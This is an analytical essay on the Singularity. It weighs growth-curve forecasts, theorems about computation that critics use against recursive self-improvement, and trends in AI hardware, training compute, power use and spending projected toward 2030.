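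He predicted that American economic growth would progressively slow from 2013 onwards. It averaged about 2.5 per cent a year from 2013 to 2024, compared with 1.8 per cent over the previous twelve years. The financial crisis lowered the earlier average, but there is no sign of a progressive decline since 2013. Transistor counts have also gone well past the limit he suggested.

Modis used a different method to forecast the end of Microsoft Windows. He argued that product life cycles get shorter as a technology approaches its ceiling, and that Windows XP, which lasted over five years before its successor appeared, marked the midpoint. Later versions should therefore have been replaced ever more quickly until the series ended in the late 2020s, but Windows 10 lasted more than six years.

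These trends may still have ceilings. The share of people online cannot exceed 100 per cent, so that curve must have one. Modis was wrong about its height, as one would expect from the table.

Modis and Kurzweil also drew opposite conclusions from the same historical data. Modis had collected 302 entries from various lists of turning points, ranging from the Big Bang to the internet, and grouped them into 28 milestones. Kurzweil used the data for a central graph in his book. Modis defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all the milestones were equally important, so a shorter gap means more change.

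If change per milestone grows exponentially, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, and the time between milestones shrinks by the same factor. Infinitely many milestones then fit into a finite time. The exponential fit puts milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, then one every six days in 2022, and infinite change less than a year later. The S-curve fit puts the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078.

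The exponential version has failed. The other version cannot be judged before 2033, and even then people would have to agree on what counts as a milestone. If historians choose the release of ChatGPT in 2022, it came thirteen years after the date predicted by the exponential curve and eleven years before the date predicted by the other. Modis himself raises a more basic doubt, that people remember recent events better than distant ones. That alone could make milestones seem to crowd together towards the present at any point in history.

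### One S-curve after another

Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that when one reaches its limit, another takes over. In computing, he lists electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. If each technology improves performance tenfold over a decade before levelling off, three in succession give a thousandfold improvement in thirty years, and over a long enough period the successive S-curves look like one exponential.

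American oil production, an example from Modis's own chapter, shows why this reply deserves to be taken seriously. Modis fitted an S-curve to cumulative US oil production since 1859. The fit was close and the curve was nearing its ceiling, which implied that annual production would keep falling. Instead, drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and annual production more than doubled between 2008 and 2023, when it reached a record. The ceiling was a limit on what people could extract with the earlier methods.

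Modis answers that a series of S-curves is bounded by a larger S-curve. He gives two historical cases, the discovery of the stable chemical elements in four phases and the building of Italy's railways in three waves. It is unsurprising that both series ended, because there are only so many stable elements to discover and a country needs only so many railways. Where nobody knows the final limit, early data cannot show where the larger curve will level off, just as they cannot for the smaller ones.

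Kurzweil's reply has a limit too, because one curve has followed another in the past but may not do so again. Jet airliners took over from propeller aircraft in the 1950s and almost doubled the speed of travel, to about 900 kilometres an hour. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976, should have been the next curve, but it was too expensive for most passengers and was withdrawn in 2003. Airliners today fly about as fast as they did in 1960. Anyone who predicts another curve needs to name a technology that could provide it and explain why people will pay for it.

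### World output since 10,000 BCE

The economist David Roodman extrapolated long-run growth more carefully in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He used estimates of the world's total economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His equation allows growth to speed up as output rises, as in the growth equation with p above 1, but adds random shocks at every moment, so it produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. In the model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

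Roodman did not think this would literally happen. He took the infinity as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could depart from its present course in either direction. This conclusion is much weaker than a forecast for 2047 and easier to defend.

Growth since about 1970 is hard to reconcile with the forecast. If p is above 1, the growth rate should rise with output, but it has fallen. According to the economic historian Angus Maddison, world output grew by almost 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973, and by only about 3 per cent a year over the next three decades. World output is now nearly five times its 1970 level, so with a p of 1.5, growth should have risen from 5 per cent a year to about 11. Random shocks could explain a decade or two of slower growth, but half a century of it suggests that something in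 the process changed.

The slowdown doesn't rule out growth speeding up again. Fifty years is less than half a per cent of Roodman's record, and earlier slumps in that record, such as the one after the Black Death, eventually ended. Someone who fitted an S-curve to the slowdown would be repeating the mistake Modis made with the internet.

The choice between these possibilities depends on what caused the acceleration. Alexander's *1960* (2019) offers an explanation that fits both von Foerster's formula and Roodman's data. For most of history, better technology fed more people, who came up with more ideas, which improved technology further. Around 1960 this loop broke because people stopped having more children as they became richer. Wealth kept growing, but it no longer led to additional inventors at the same rate.

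On this account, AI could restore the feedback loop if it let people turn money directly into researchers. The historical growth curves cannot show whether it will, because they cover only a period when every new researcher had to be born and raised.

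## Do theorems about computation forbid it?

Unlike a growth curve, which describes only what has happened so far, a mathematical proof could rule out the Singularity, since no later invention would overturn it. Logicians and computer scientists have proved that no computer program can solve certain problems, and several critics have tried to show that the Singularity is impossible for the same kind of reason. Nobody disputes the theorems they rely on, but the theorems are about proofs, programs and searches. Each critic therefore has to add a premise that connects them to intelligence, and the argument usually fails at that premise.

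### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on sets of rules for proving theorems, of the kind a computer could apply. If such rules are consistent and cover basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that they cannot prove. His example is a statement G that amounts to "these rules do not prove G". If the rules proved G, they would contradict themselves. So if they are consistent, they don't prove G, and G is therefore true.

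The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. A machine that proves theorems follows a set of rules, so there is a statement, G, that it cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, which means she can do something the machine can't. Since the same reasoning applies to every machine, he concluded that she is not a machine.

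The weak point is the claim that she can see that G is true. Gödel showed only that G is true *if* the rules are consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To get further than the machine, she has to know that its rules are consistent, and it is hard to see how she could if they are complicated enough to match everything human mathematicians do. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on his rules for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

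People also have blind spots of this kind. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with a sentence along the lines of "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Anyone else can assert it consistently, but that doesn't make them more intelligent than Lucas.

In his list of papers on AI and computation, Chalmers calls Penrose's attempt "ultimately unsuccessful", though he credits it with a new argument that many commentators had overlooked. The argument assumes that we know our own reasoning is sound. Chalmers blames its failure on this assumption, which leads to a contradiction whether or not we are machines.

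Even if Lucas were right, a machine that could not recognise its own G as true might outdo people at physics, business and most of mathematics. Vinge's biological route would also remain possible, because a genetically improved human brain would keep whatever lets people surpass machines. The computer scientist William Rapaport notes in *Will AI Succeed?* that no proof that some part of thought is beyond computation has won the general acceptance that the halting problem proof has.

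### Can a machine tell whether its successor is better?

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. Suppose one could. You could then write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior and does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop, and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The first program would therefore be wrong about the second.

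In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result about halting to almost every property of what programs compute. Suppose you had a test that could tell whether any given program plays good chess. To find out whether a program P halts, you could write a new program that runs P and then plays like a grandmaster. The new program plays good chess exactly when P halts, so your test would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

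*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists Rice's theorem among the obstacles to recursive self-improvement, since a machine that searches all possible programs for a better successor has to test the ones it finds. The theorem is an obstacle only if the machine needs a test that works on every program, and Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a particular purpose avoid the problem. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) likewise studies when it is logically possible to prove that an *arbitrary* intelligent machine will behave in a certain way. Such proofs do exist for some particular programs, including two of those that checked the Riemann proof.

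A machine could also test its successor by running it. Rice's theorem covers what a program does on every possible input, with unlimited time. To find out whether the successor answers 90 of 100 given questions correctly within an hour, the machine can run it for an hour. The result may be misleading, as any exam result may be, but no theorem rules out such a test.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. It would miss every improvement whose benefit it couldn't prove, but it would only need to recognise enough of the good changes, not all of them.

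Löb's theorem is a greater obstacle for a machine that requires proof. It implies that no consistent set of rules of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. If a machine had to prove a successor's reasoning sound before switching it on, it therefore couldn't approve one that reasoned by the same rules as itself, or by stronger ones. Each successor would have to use weaker rules than the last. People train successors without such proofs. For example, professors teach students who become better mathematicians than they are.

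Yampolskiy raises two difficulties that have little to do with undecidability. First, one successor may be better at chess and another at poker, and someone has to decide which counts as the improvement. Second, nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above one's own. Testing is easier in fields where checking a result takes less skill than producing it. A weak chess player can see who won a game, and the proof checker Lean can check a proof that no one understands. In fields without such checks, like foreign policy, the difficulty of testing may well slow a self-improving machine down.

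Walsh also points out that no gain in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy agrees but replies that a machine can be superintelligent without solving them, since there are many solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Human intelligence doesn't depend on solving undecidable problems either.

### Can a program write something more complex than itself?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A file of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

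If a program of 1,000 bits outputs a file without taking any input, the file's complexity is at most about 1,000 bits, because the program is itself a description of the file. So a program without input cannot write another of much greater complexity. Matt Mahoney, whose proof Yampolskiy reports, applied this to a series of self-improving programs in which each writes the next. You can specify the millionth program with only the first program and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write down, less than three letters of text. The millionth program is therefore at most about 20 bits more complex than the first. Yampolskiy concludes that such a series could gain very little knowledge in practice.

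This would limit intelligence if a more intelligent program had to be more complex. But a program that plays perfect chess by searching through every possible game would fit on a few pages. It is useless only because it would take far too long to choose a move, and Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a practical example. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess and no human games, and within a day of playing against itself it was beating one of the best chess programs in the world. Its trained network consists of millions of numbers, but a fairly short training program produced them all. If that program's random choices came from a short seed, the trained network was hardly more complex, in Kolmogorov's sense, than the untrained one, which moved at random.

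The theorem also applies only to a program that receives no new information. A human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in roughly 750 megabytes, and people get everything else they know from their surroundings. A machine with access to a laboratory or the internet could do the same.

Yampolskiy also sketches a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, and then rewrites itself into one that can. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. By this reasoning, Andrew Wiles could prove Fermat's Last Theorem as a baby, because he later learned how. The argument is correct if "can" means "could eventually, after any amount of learning", but in that sense learning never makes anyone more able. A program that spends a year redesigning itself, and then solves in an hour what used to take it a century,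 has improved in the way that matters to Good's argument.

### Bringsjord's classes of machine

Selmer Bringsjord argues from the theory of computation that Chalmers's case for the Singularity must fail. He sorts machines into classes by what they could compute with unlimited time and memory. Ordinary computers belong to a class he calls M2. The next class up, M3, contains hypothetical machines that could solve problems that no ordinary program can solve, such as the halting problem. He argues that an M2 machine can never create an M3 machine, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. He adds that people are in M3, in which case AI cannot even match them.

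Chalmers replies that intelligence doesn't depend on the class. If people are in M2, then so are mice, apes and Einstein, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any of them is near the top. An M2 machine might also be able to create an M3 machine, because the theorem covers only machines that work with their own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no ordinary program can reproduce, an ordinary computer could direct the assembly of a device that uses them.

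Bringsjord's claim that people are in M3 raises a separate problem for his argument. Chalmers sees little reason to accept the claim, since he thinks the arguments from Gödel fail. But even if human brains are in M3, some natural process puts them there, and engineers could presumably use that process too.

According to Yampolskiy's summary, the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann argues that human-level intelligence has an upper bound in a similar hierarchy and that machines are unlikely to exceed it. Yet he expects machines to solve the problems that people can solve, much faster and more reliably than people do, which is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

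What a mind could do with unlimited time is a poor guide to what it will do before it dies. So even if people and AI are both in M2, it doesn't follow that a person could understand anything an AI could, although some people draw that conclusion. The writer Gwern Branwen answers them in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might understand human civilisation, but there will never be such an ant.

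### Minds as complex systems

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a conclusion similar to Bringsjord's with a different argument. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument in steps. The human brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. But such a model of a complex system is mathematically impossible. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is the Singularity.

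Landgrebe and Smith say they mean the same kind of impossibility as in the halting problem. Rapaport objects that they offer no such proof. He says they show at most that known methods fail on complex systems, and that someone may find a new one. Landgrebe and Smith answer that this would take a discovery greater than the calculus, and that physicists of the stature of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and points out that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either. Specialists in complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith cite in their book don't share this pessimism. They call such systems "algorithmic" and reject the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

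The claim that engineers must emulate the brain is even harder to defend. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Engineers also built steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves count among the systems that resist full mathematical analysis. Small errors in a model of a person's brain may well grow until the model no longer predicts that person's next thought, but a machine can be intelligent without making such predictions.

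Much of the book's case depends on requiring machines to be perfect. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport replies that human drivers aren't that reliable, and that the useful comparison is the total number of serious accidents. He makes the same point about language. Landgrebe and Smith write that it is impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network that responds appropriately to any conversation as a whole. In 2023, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably produced such responses already, although he denied that it understood them.

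### Problems that grow too fast

Turing's and Rice's theorems are about problems that no program can solve, however long it runs. Computational complexity theory deals with problems that programs can solve, but only with an amount of time or memory that rises steeply as the problems get larger. These problems are a more serious worry, because a superhuman machine would face them whenever it made a plan or designed a molecule.

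Suppose a planner has to make n yes-or-no decisions that together satisfy a long list of conditions. Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, or SAT. The obvious method is to try all 2^n combinations. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second takes about a second for 30 decisions, but 37 years for 60. Because 2^10 is 1,024, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more decisions in the same time.

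The table shows how much a thousandfold increase in speed achieves for other kinds of problem.

| Work needed for a problem of size n | Size a computer 1,000 times faster can handle |
|---|---|
| Proportional to n | 1,000 times as large |
| Proportional to n² | 32 times as large |
| Proportional to n³ | 10 times as large |
| Proportional to 2^n | Larger by 10 |

Most computer scientists believe that every method for solving SAT, not just exhaustive search, becomes hopelessly slow on some large cases. This follows if P and NP are different, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in time proportional to some fixed power of n, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check that quickly.

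Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, used the point against Vinge in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, a blog post that Branwen quotes at length. Naam observed that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, yet simulating chemistry is still hard, because even the fastest and crudest methods need work that grows with at least the square of the size of the system. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows in the same way, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

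The 70 per cent figure comes from the square root of 2, which is 1.41, or about 70 per cent of 2. But by the same formula, a team with an intelligence of 1 could have designed only an AI with an intelligence of 1, so the example contradicts its own starting assumption. Branwen adds that an AI that could design only stupider successors would do better to copy itself.

In his more careful follow-up post, Naam assumes that an intelligence of 1 can create an intelligence of 2, and that the difficulty of creating an intelligence rises with its square. If each machine works in proportion to its own intelligence and has the same time as its predecessor, the series runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and levels off without reaching 4, much as Walsh's series of halving gains levels off.

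Naam's curve levels off because each machine gets the same time and starts its design from nothing. Branwen objects that one could equally say that each doubling of intelligence takes more computing than the last, in which case the series need not converge. The growth equation confirms this. Suppose that reaching intelligence I takes total work proportional to I², that machines work at a rate proportional to I, and that every machine builds on its predecessors' work. The two effects cancel, so dI/dt is constant and intelligence rises by the same amount every year without limit. Naam is right that this is not an explosion, but his curves leave out hardware that improves for other reasons. If hardware speed doubles every two years, intelligence in this model eventually doubles every two years as well.

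If the difficulty of designing a better mind rises exponentially with intelligence, as Naam thinks quite possible, even exponentially better hardware produces only linear gains. Vinge's half-joking law about software describes the same pattern. We cannot use complexity theory to determine which case we are in, because nobody has stated the design task as a mathematical problem whose difficulty could be calculated. Naam guessed the exponent in his model by analogy with chemistry.

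The computer scientist Drew McDermott tried to make the link exact. Chalmers's second premise relies on an "extendible" method of building AI, one people can easily improve. McDermott took this to mean that each improved program must quickly solve every case of a problem as hard as SAT, up to a size that keeps growing. If P and NP are different, no method can do this indefinitely. Chalmers replied that he needed extendibility only for the short step from human-level AI to something slightly better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied more generally that an intelligence explosion only requires programs to vastly outperform people, who can't solve every case either. According to Muehlhauser, McDermott accepted this.

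### Why hard problems are often manageable

The theorems about SAT and similar problems apply to methods that must find an exact answer in every case, including the worst. The cases people care about usually have structure that a program can exploit. Branwen cites a planning program by Jussi Rintanen that found a plan for a set of satellites by solving a SAT problem with almost 20 million variables in 14.5 seconds. Exhaustive search, at a billion combinations a second, could handle at most 54 variables in a year.

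An approximate answer is also often good enough. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is at least as hard as SAT. Programs have solved it exactly for 85,900 locations, and by 2007 they had found a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Naam gave some cases of protein folding as an example of exponential difficulty, but in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, by learning from known structures instead of simulating the physics.

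Some problems do stay hard in typical cases, and modern encryption relies on them. A computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every 128-bit key, and one a thousand times faster would still need ten billion. A superhuman machine would probably have to find another way to read an encrypted message. Branwen lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, such as planting bugs in computers intercepted in the post and exploiting faults in common software. He thinks the mathematics of the cipher is often one of the least important factors in whether a secret stays safe.

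Even where a better machine can solve only slightly larger problems, a slight advantage may decide a contest. Branwen compares the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human chess player ever, with that of Komodo, the leading chess program of 2016. The gap of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94 per game. If every game has a winner, Komodo wins a five-game match 99.8 per cent of the time. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by one percentage point a year can end up with a fortune. But not every advantage accumulates like this, since a slightly better weather forecast, for example, doesn't improve the next one.

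Chess and Go are hard problems in the theorists' sense, at least on boards of unlimited size. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, cited both as games computers had mastered, but argued that harder problems would keep mathematicians in work. Branwen points out that these examples undermine the argument, because deciding who wins from a given Go position may be even harder than the problems in NP. The best Go programs beat every human player, even though none plays perfectly.

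They can do so because people face the same limits. In a passage Branwen quotes, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes that a difference between P and NP would plausibly restrict human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would need only better rules of thumb than ours, not the ability to solve every problem in NP. Complexity classes also ignore constant factors. Two programs that each need n² steps belong to the same class even if one runs on hardware a million times faster and can handle problems a thousand times as large in the same time.

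Naam's argument is therefore strongest where a task requires exact answers to hard problems without useful structure. The difficulty of such problems could also slow a self-improving AI if designing minds requires solving them. But AI could still change the world by being copied. If people could run a million programs of ordinary human ability on cheap hardware, the economy would change, even though none of the programs could solve a larger SAT problem than a person can.

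### What would self-improvement require?

Some recent theorists have asked what a machine would need in order to keep improving itself, rather than whether it could. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts from a puzzle that occupied von Neumann in the 1940s. Machines usually make things simpler than themselves, but living things have had descendants more complex than they were. Von Neumann suggested that machines below a critical level of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines at least as complex as themselves.

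His design for a machine above that level includes a blueprint of the machine and uses it twice. A constructor follows the blueprint to build a new machine, and a copier duplicates the blueprint without interpreting it, so that the new machine gets one too. Programmers use the same trick to write a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The quine contains a template of itself and prints that template with a copy of the template inserted into it.

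This answers an objection that Yampolskiy raised in 2015. He argued that a machine that modelled itself completely would need all its memory for the model, then more memory to record the result, which it would also have to model, and so on forever. A quine contains a full description of itself without this regress because it uses the description as both instructions and data. Kleene's second recursion theorem is more general. For any computable transformation of programs, some program behaves exactly like its transformed version. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the outcome and modifies its code accordingly.

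They prove that, in their model, a program of this kind can reach any other program through a finite series of modifications. They also prove a kind of converse, that a finite, self-contained program with complete control over its own modification must contain a complete description of itself and an interpreter for that description. Neither result guarantees that the changes are improvements, and they confirm that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement. Their claim that sustained self-improvement requires this sort of introspection remains a conjecture.

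Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that today's language models meet the condition. The models' knowledge of their own abilities is patchy and often unreliable. There is also no evidence that they can read and control their own weights, the billions of numbers that determine their behaviour. These would not fit into the text a model can process at once. In practice, systems that rewrite parts of their own code rely on outside tests to find out whether a change has helped.

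These are real obstacles for a program working alone. They matter less to RUNAWAY, because a machine can build a better machine without understanding itself. Human engineers have no blueprint of their own brains, yet they built programs that beat them at chess. An AI system would need a description of its successor, and its makers keep its code and weights in files that it could work on piece by piece.

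### A test for impossibility proofs

Any proof that intelligence cannot rise far above some level should be consistent with the intelligence that already exists. Branwen makes this point with a parable about two nematode worms, which have 302 neurons each. One worm argues that larger brains would be a waste, because solving mazes is exponentially hard and a creature with thousands of neurons would find its way only slightly better than a worm. The worm reaches this false conclusion from premises much like those of the argument from complexity.

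The same test works with chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of ours. If thinking were exhaustive search, three times the computing power would let people consider only one or two more yes-or-no decisions than chimpanzees can, and the two species would live in much the same way. Part of the real difference comes from language and shared knowledge, but machines can have those too. The arguments about testing and modelling fail in a similar way, because evolution produced human brains by keeping changes that worked, without a mathematical model of the brain or a general test for better ones.

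A proof that fails this test is wrong, but its failure doesn't show that machines will go as far beyond people as people are beyond chimpanzees. There could be a limit just above human ability. People can prove that some activities have one. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so no machine will ever play better than a sensible ten-year-old. That proof passes the test because it still allows the ten-year-old to beat a toddler. Nobody has found a similar limit for mathematics, engineering or AI research.

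## Does the slowing of Moore's law undercut the prediction?

Vinge's date for the Singularity depended on computers continuing to improve as they had for decades. In 1993 he also described what people would see if the Singularity never happened. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computers would be very powerful by then, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see the period as a golden age, but it would be the end of progress.

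One important measure of performance did level off at about that time, though for a different reason.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. From the mid-1980s until about 2004, ordinary processors got faster mainly because their clocks did. Engineers could keep raising clock speeds because of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues published in 1974. Under this rule, if transistors shrink and their voltage falls in proportion, each square millimetre of chip uses the same power as before.

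The power a switching transistor uses is proportional to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its old size, so that a transistor takes up about half the area. Capacitance and voltage also fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. The chip can now hold twice as many transistors, each running 40 per cent faster, without getting hotter.

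Around 2005 this stopped working, because engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch on, and if they lower that threshold too far, current leaks through the transistor even when it is off. With the voltage fixed, the calculation becomes 0.7 × 1.4, or about 1. Each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation and would be 32 times as high after five. Intel cancelled two planned processors in 2004 after running into this problem.

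Clock speeds have hardly risen since 2004, when the fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second. If speeds had risen by 40 per cent every two years, processors would now run at about 150 billion cycles a second, but they run at four to six billion.

Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. This helps only with work that the processors can share. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, adding processors can never make the program more than ten times as fast, a limit given by Amdahl's law. But training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, which thousands of small processors can do together.

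Vinge was right about the decade in which hardware would level off but wrong about the cause. He expected it to happen because software could not cope with the complexity of chip design, which would also have been a bad sign for machine intelligence. Clock speeds actually stopped rising because transistors leak current, which is not evidence that software had failed. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. An engineer placing one every second would need about 2,500 years, so software has to do nearly all of that work.

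Flat clock speeds are a more serious problem for what Vinge called weak superhumanity, an ordinary mind running very fast. Extra processors let people run more minds at once, but a single mind's thoughts have to happen in sequence. Chips may still be able to run a mind much faster than a brain does, since neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. How much faster depends on how many clock cycles a chip needs to reproduce one round of firing.

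### Four trends that people call Moore's law

Moore's law is about the number of transistors on a chip, and whether it has slowed depends on what counts as a chip. Intel's Pentium had 3.1 million transistors in 1993. Nvidia's Blackwell, which went on sale in late 2024, has 208 billion. That is sixteen doublings in thirty-one years, or about one every two years, as Moore's law predicts. But Blackwell is two pieces of silicon joined together, each with 104 billion transistors, only 30 per cent more than its predecessor, the H100. Nvidia's largest chip in 2017 had 21 billion on a single piece about the same size as one of Blackwell's, so density has been doubling only about every three years.

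Buyers care more about how much calculation a dollar buys than about transistor counts. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips sold at the end of 2025 did about two and a half times as much calculation per dollar as those sold at the beginning of 2023. The improvement averages 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and has roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar also rose by 49 per cent a year over that longer period. These are peak figures from specification sheets, and real programs get less.

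Performance rose faster than density because designers devoted more of each chip to the calculations that neural networks need. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, credits such specialisation along with rising transistor counts and better manufacturing. Designers can specialise a chip only so far, however. Many AI chips also gained speed by working with shorter numbers, 16 binary digits long instead of 32, then eight and now four, and a number cannot be shorter than one digit. (Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar adjust for this.)

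Gains in energy efficiency have slowed more clearly. Walsh cites Koomey's law, which states that the number of calculations a computer can do per unit of energy has doubled every 19 months since the 1950s. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a doubling time of two years for the leading AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports about 28 months for whole AI supercomputers, based on data from some 500 of them.

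The compute used to train the largest AI models has grown far faster than any of these. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020.

| Trend | Yearly growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
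| Transistor density, Nvidia's largest AI chips, 2017–2024 | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| Performance per watt, leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 1.34 | 2.4 years |
| Performance per dollar, AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 1.7 years |
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 | 5.2 months |

Someone who says that Moore's law is dying and someone who says that AI computing is exploding can therefore both be right.

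### How much of the growth did companies buy?

Faster chips explain only a small part of the last row. Epoch AI broke down an earlier estimate that training compute had grown 4.2 times a year since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.69 times as many chips, trained for 1.53 times as long, and had chips that were 1.41 times as fast. (These multiply to 3.6 instead of 4.2 because some models lack data on one factor or another.) On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth. Over six years, they alone would have raised training compute about eightfold, but it rose by a factor of about 10,000.

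According to Epoch AI, the cost of training the largest models has grown 3.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before, which is close to the measured improvement in chips. The rest of the growth in compute comes from higher spending.

Moore's law could therefore slow down without anyone noticing much, as long as spending kept rising at this rate. But spending can't keep rising this fast for long. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and the cost rises 3.5 times a year, the equivalent run costs $150 billion in 2030 and $22 trillion in 2034, more than two-thirds of what the United States now produces in a year.

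### What chips, power and money allow until 2030

AI companies have so far been willing to pay for more computing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, expects clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2030 if the trend continues. It argues that AI companies' revenue could justify the expense if that revenue also keeps growing as it has.

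Electricity may be a tighter limit than money. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 300 megawatts. If the trend continues, the largest in June 2030 will need nine gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce and more than any existing industrial site uses.

Builders are still roughly on that path. The largest site in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, has a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The largest planned site, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the spring of 2028, close to the 2,400 that yearly doubling from 300 megawatts gives for March 2028. Reaching nine gigawatts two years later would require a site four times the size of Microsoft's,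 unless developers split a training run between several sites, as some have begun to do.

Construction times have been less of an obstacle than they seemed. In an earlier analysis of why compute growth might slow, Epoch AI noted that Meta expected its Hyperion site to pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now projects that the site will reach about 1.6 gigawatts in 2028.

Even so, construction plans suggest some slowing. The computing capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months between August 2024 and June 2026. In November 2026 the largest site, Colossus 2, had the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Two more doublings would bring that to six million by January 2028, but the largest site that Epoch AI expects by then is Hyperion, with 3.7 million. Companies may announce larger sites, although little time remains to build them.

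Chip production also grows more slowly than training compute. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, so if training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run needs a share of new chips that doubles every year. If the largest run needed 3 per cent of them in 2026, the largest run in 2030 would need 48 per cent, and developers also need chips to serve their customers.

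Longer training cannot make up the difference. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If a run lasts longer than that, a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish first.

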